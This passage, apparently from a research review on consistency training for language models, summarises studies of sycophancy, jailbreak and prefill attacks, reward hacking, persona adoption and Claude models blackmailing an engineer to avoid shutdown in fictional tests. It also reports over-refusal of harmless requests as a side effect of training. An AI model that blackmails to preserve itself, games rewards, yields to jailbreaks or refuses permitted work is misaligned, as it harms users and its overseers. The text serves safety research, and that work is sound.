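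Mendelson and Belinkov's probes showed that information about a shortcut remained available in NLI models, whereas patching shows that the heads still affect the assistant's answers when a cue succeeds. A model could meet the consistency objective on its training prompts while other cues still affect its answers through these heads.

### Removing 1,000 weights

A fix can also act on a model's weights directly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for weights that support giving way to a user and set them to zero. If w is a weight and ℓ is the loss on a sycophantic response, removing w changes the loss by approximately

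change = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive value means the response should become less likely. They averaged this value over 512 examples in which a user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a correct one. They then kept the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and removed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest, about one in ten million of the weights they considered.

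The table shows how often users talked each model out of a correct answer, in percent. The test questions are new in every row.

| Form of pressure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in the selection examples | 57.4 → 37.5 | 51.3 → 29.4 |
| User wants a particular answer | 57.7 → 38.7 | 73.6 → 36.0 |
| User pushes back after the answer | 84.7 → 48.6 | 38.1 → 14.8 |
| User gives a reason for the wrong answer | 89.7 → 55.4 | 72.1 → 45.5 |

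If the last three rows are counted as held-out types, the transfer ratio is about 1.1 for both models. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location made almost no difference, and scores on most general tasks stayed within a few points.

This is the strongest transfer in these internal studies, but the task was easier than transferring from a suggestion to a black square. Every form of pressure came from a user's words, and the selection examples already included challenges in a second turn. Even with familiar wording, the fix removed only 35% of sycophantic answers in Llama and 43% in Qwen.

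Pruning also made the models less responsive to correct information. When a source described as reliable gave the correct answer to a question that Llama had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 6.1 before pruning but by only 2.9 afterwards. Shapira and colleagues had used no examples of reliable sources to choose which weights to prune. When they repeated the selection using only such examples, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with new samples gave 70 to 85% overlap, so the two behaviours share some weights but also depend on different ones.

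The shared mechanism did not extend to every behaviour called sycophancy. Pruning did not consistently reduce agreement with users' personal views or excessive praise for their work.

Larger models show a similar link between resisting users and resisting sources, although only in their answers. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21% of the time and credible sources' suggestions 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source gave the correct one, so Opus 5 was sometimes wrong to resist.

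### From a shared route to transfer

As in the earlier example of two cues with a shared gain, weakening the shared heads should weaken every cue that passes through them. Correct suggestions and reliable sources should therefore lose influence too, and the attention-scaling and pruning experiments both found this kind of loss.

The same example showed that training on one cue may mostly change how the model detects that cue. The fixes are in the layers before the heads and have a weaker effect on held-out cues and new positions, both of which are compatible with this explanation. But a fix in those layers is not necessarily specific to one cue, because the swaps between Tulu and OLMo versions changed the effects of several cue types through layers just below the heads.

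The layer swaps on consistency-trained models pooled trained and held-out cues, so they can't show which explanation is right. If the same copied weights reproduced the fixes for both kinds of cue, training would probably have changed something the cues share. If a block reproduced only the trained cue's fixes, the change there would be more specific to that cue. Even a fully shared fix would leave some cue-following in models like Qwen 2.5 14B, where much of the cue's influence travels outside the main heads.

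## Transfer to other behaviours and larger training runs

Most tests of consistency training use multiple-choice questions, where a cue points to one option. Other kinds of added text can also change a model's behaviour. A *jailbreak*, for example, surrounds a harmful request with text meant to stop the model from refusing. Consistency training can treat that text as a cue, with the bare request as the clean prompt and the model's refusal as the target. Researchers have tried this, and some have checked whether training against one kind of failure affects another.

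### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

Irpan and colleagues trained each model on roughly 800 to 1,300 harmful requests that it refused when asked directly but answered when jailbroken. They tested the models on jailbreaks from two sources, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest. To see whether the models had simply become quicker to refuse, they also used two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, XSTest and WildJailbreak. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent:

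| Training | ClearHarm attacks that worked | WildGuardTest attacks that worked | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Preference training | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |

BCT removed 96% of successful attacks on ClearHarm and 82% on WildGuardTest. However, every training target was a refusal, so a model could do well on the training data by refusing more often. Gemini did this to some extent, as its refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests rose from 2% to 27%. This is similar to the loss of correct cues in the multiple-choice tests. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless lookalikes to the training data to solve the problem, but did not try it. The two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, so the size of the increase in refusals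 is uncertain.

ACT was sometimes more selective. On Gemma 2 27B, it lowered the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71% to 14%, and the model answered slightly more of the harmless requests than before. On Gemma 3 4B, it lowered the success rate only from 89% to 72%.

The attacks used for testing included some jailbreaks that the models had seen in training and others they had not. Irpan and colleagues do not report results for the two groups separately, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio.

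### An attacker that learns

Han and colleagues compared BCT with their own method, OPCT, on harmful requests left out of training. Attacks from a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded 32 to 38% of the time on the untrained models and at most 4% of the time after either method.

They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attacker could see the defended model's responses and revise its prompts, making up to 40 attempts per request. The table shows the percentage of 83 new requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

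| Model | No defence | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Han and colleagues write in their abstract that BCT defended successfully 87% of the time on average, but in their introduction they write that the attacker broke 87% of cases. Their detailed results show an average attack success rate of about 10%, which roughly matches the abstract, so the introduction has the figure backwards.

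BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b came from a badly damaged model. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 91% to 7%, compared with 88% after OPCT. The BCT runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the OPCT runs, which may account for some of the damage. On Qwen3-8B, however, OPCT lowered accuracy on the same problems from 81% to 59%, about as much as BCT did.

The attacker started from example jailbreaks in the same broad family as those the defended models had trained on, so the experiment is a demanding test of new wordings but not of a new type of attack.

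### Other kinds of prompt pair

Han and colleagues also reversed the usual arrangement by giving extra information to the frozen copy of the model instead of the copy in training. In one example, a user asks how to cool an unventilated storage room with dry ice. The frozen copy's prompt also includes a warning that dry ice needs ventilation because it releases carbon dioxide. The copy in training gets only the question and learns to respond as if it had received the warning.

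The training questions covered medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, while the test questions covered animals, children and outdoor activities. A model therefore had to bring up safety facts that it had not trained on. The score is the share of facts for which the model passes at least a threshold fraction of the questions, averaged over nine thresholds. Five of the thresholds are above 90%, so a model that passed 90% of the questions on every fact would score only 0.44.

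OPCT scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and about the same on the third. Llama 3.1 8B's score on related harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81 because it began to refuse some of them. The gains show that consistency training can carry over to new subjects, but the models learned to use knowledge they already had, which is a different task from ignoring a new cue.

In political consistency training, neither prompt in a pair is clean. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of a debate, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The evaluation has a model argue for and against each subject, then compares the tone and helpfulness of its responses. The goal is equal treatment, so the model still has to respond to the part of the prompt that changes. Consistency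 alone is not enough, because a model could be equally unhelpful to both sides.

### From one failure to another

Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B against one failure at a time and tested it on others. They studied sycophancy, jailbreaks, increasingly frustrated responses when a user rejects every answer for 20 turns, and harmful compliance when an attacker supplies the first words of the model's response, which they call a *prefill attack*.

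For sycophancy, they used *MLPCT*, which matches activity inside the model's feed-forward layers, the parts that process each token separately. For the other failures, they used BCT. Lower is better in every column:

| Trained against | Sycophancy, relative to untrained model | Frustration, 0 to 10 | Extra compliance from prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
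| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against jailbreaks reduced sycophancy by 58% and frustration by 82%. Transfer in other directions was much weaker or harmful. Training against frustration reduced sycophancy by only 6%, a transfer ratio of 0.07. Training against sycophancy increased frustration, with a ratio of about −0.3.

The benefits of jailbreak training are hard to interpret because it barely changed its own target, with the ClearHarm score going from 0.49 to 0.51. Some of the gains elsewhere may come from fine-tuning in general, since training a control only on ordinary instructions also lowered frustration, from 4.50 to 3.20. The improvement on prefill attacks is also uncertain, because the untrained model's rate on a different set of harmful requests was 0.36, close to the rates in the table after training. In a post about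 the paper, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say they cherry-picked the strongest fixes for these tests.

The effect of frustration training on responses to harmful requests is also unclear. The ClearHarm score rose from 0.49 to 0.87, but Gautam and colleagues label these numbers as successful attacks in one table and as refusals in another. Their text describes the change as both a loss and a gain in safety. Unless they correct one of the tables, this result can't count as either positive or negative transfer.

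The frustration-trained model showed clearer signs of harm on other tests. On Chua and colleagues' set of cues, average cue following rose only slightly, from 30.9% to 33.0%, but the effect of an argument for a wrong answer grew by 14 points. Gupta and colleagues had found that the same cue also had a stronger effect after ordinary BCT. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to engage politely with objections, which is appropriate when the user gives no reason but not when the reason is misleading.

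The effect of frustration training also depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. Gautam and colleagues added biographical facts about a notorious person to a prompt and scored the alignment of the model's answers from 0 to 100. Frustration training raised the score from 53 to 63 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 78 to 48 when they came after. The control's score also fell in the second case, to 68, so fine-tuning in general explains about a third of the loss.

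### Damage to wanted behaviour

The methods that match internal activity did worst on frustration. ACT, AttCT and MLPCT raised the score from 4.50 to between 5.31 and 6.11, while BCT lowered it to 0.54. Gautam and colleagues argue that internal matching suits a short piece of added text, where the rest of the prompt has a clean counterpart. Most of a 20-turn conversation has no counterpart in the original question. Prefill attacks don't change the prompt, so there is nothing in it to match. AttCT had no effect on these attacks in Gemma, and ACT raised the extra compliance from 36% to 80%.

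In a separate experiment, researchers tried to stop a Gemma model from adopting a person's persona after reading biographical facts about them. They trained it with BCT or MLPCT on facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 historical and fictional figures. Before training, the model adopted the persona of a harmful figure 93% of the time and of a harmless one 97% of the time. Both methods reduced both rates to zero. For answers given after facts about harmless figures, MLPCT lowered the alignment score from 90 to 60, while BCT raised it to 100.

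Training with BCT on facts about Gandhi worked equally well, so the model had learned to resist more than just villain personas. This is strong transfer to new people, but the test questions were also in the training pool and the prompts had the same general form. The result is therefore closer to transfer to new wordings than to a new type of cue. BCT also stopped the model from adopting harmless personas that a user might want.

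### Consistency in misaligned models

Consistency training assumes that a model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when this is not true. They applied seven methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways:

- *Reward hacking*: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
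- *Emergent misalignment*: misbehaving broadly after training on a narrow kind of harmful advice.
- *Sycophancy*: confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
- *Spurious correlation*: judging restaurant reviews by a planted feature, such as a mention of ambiance.

Only two of the seven methods, BCT and ACT, train a model to ignore a cue. The other five enforce some form of agreement among the model's own outputs. One samples three responses and trains on the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Another keeps only responses that agree across answer formats, and a third has the model revise its first draft. These methods can make a model more consistent without showing it the same prompt with and without a cue, so their results provide little evidence about transfer between cues.

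The table shows the percentage of runs in which the misbehaviour became less common. For BCT and ACT, the average change in its rate, in percentage points, is in parentheses.

| Misbehaviour | All methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63 | 95 (−48.5) | 100 (−55.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72 | 95 (−17.5) | 95 (−17.2) |
| Spurious correlation | 50 | 70 (−13.2) | 30 (+9.5) |
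| Sycophancy | 25 | 35 (+10.0) | 10 (+18.8) |

The spurious correlation is the closest of the four to an NLI shortcut. BCT reduced it on average and ACT increased it, but with 20 runs per method, neither change is clearly different from chance. The same is true of BCT's effect on sycophancy, but ACT clearly made sycophancy worse.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier sycophancy results to their starting models, which were already so sycophantic that their responses to prompts without cues often contained the behaviour. Training then copied it to the cued prompts. Ordinary assistants are less prone to this problem. Consistency training raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 20 points in base Llama models but had almost no effect in the versions already trained as assistants.

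They also considered whether methods that choose among several responses tend to choose the misaligned ones. Such a method should increase misbehaviour if higher-scoring responses are more often misaligned, and reduce it if they are less often so. In most cases, the scores had little relation to misalignment. A control that trained on a single response, without any selection, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, and left sycophancy about the same. Further training on a model's own outputs therefore explains much of what the agreement methods achieved. It explains less of BCT's effect on reward hacking, since the control lowered the rate by only 7 points.

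Consistency training also increased compliance with harmful requests as a side effect. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. The final level was still low, but testing only for the targeted misbehaviour would have missed the change.

### Narrow and broad alignment training

Companies that train assistants face the same question about transfer on a larger scale. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

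They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. They then generated the training responses with extra instructions about ethics and removed those instructions before training, much as Han and colleagues did with safety facts. The new responses explained the assistant's values more fully, and the rate fell to about 3%. A larger dataset of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

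But training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. It still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received broader training instead.

The best alternative was a set of conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. It matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model trained on it also did better in the audits. The improvement also depended on the last step in making the dataset, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training.

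Other broad data also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted the test scenarios. Adding varied instructions and unused tools to ordinary safety training slightly improved results on the dilemmas. These results fit Chua and colleagues' finding that BCT transferred better when the trained cue varied, but Anthropic also taught its models reasons for acting well, which is not an aim of BCT.

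Earlier training can also affect how far later training carries over. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Haiku- and Sonnet-class Claude models. They acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence on whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable, and that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic actions on its own.
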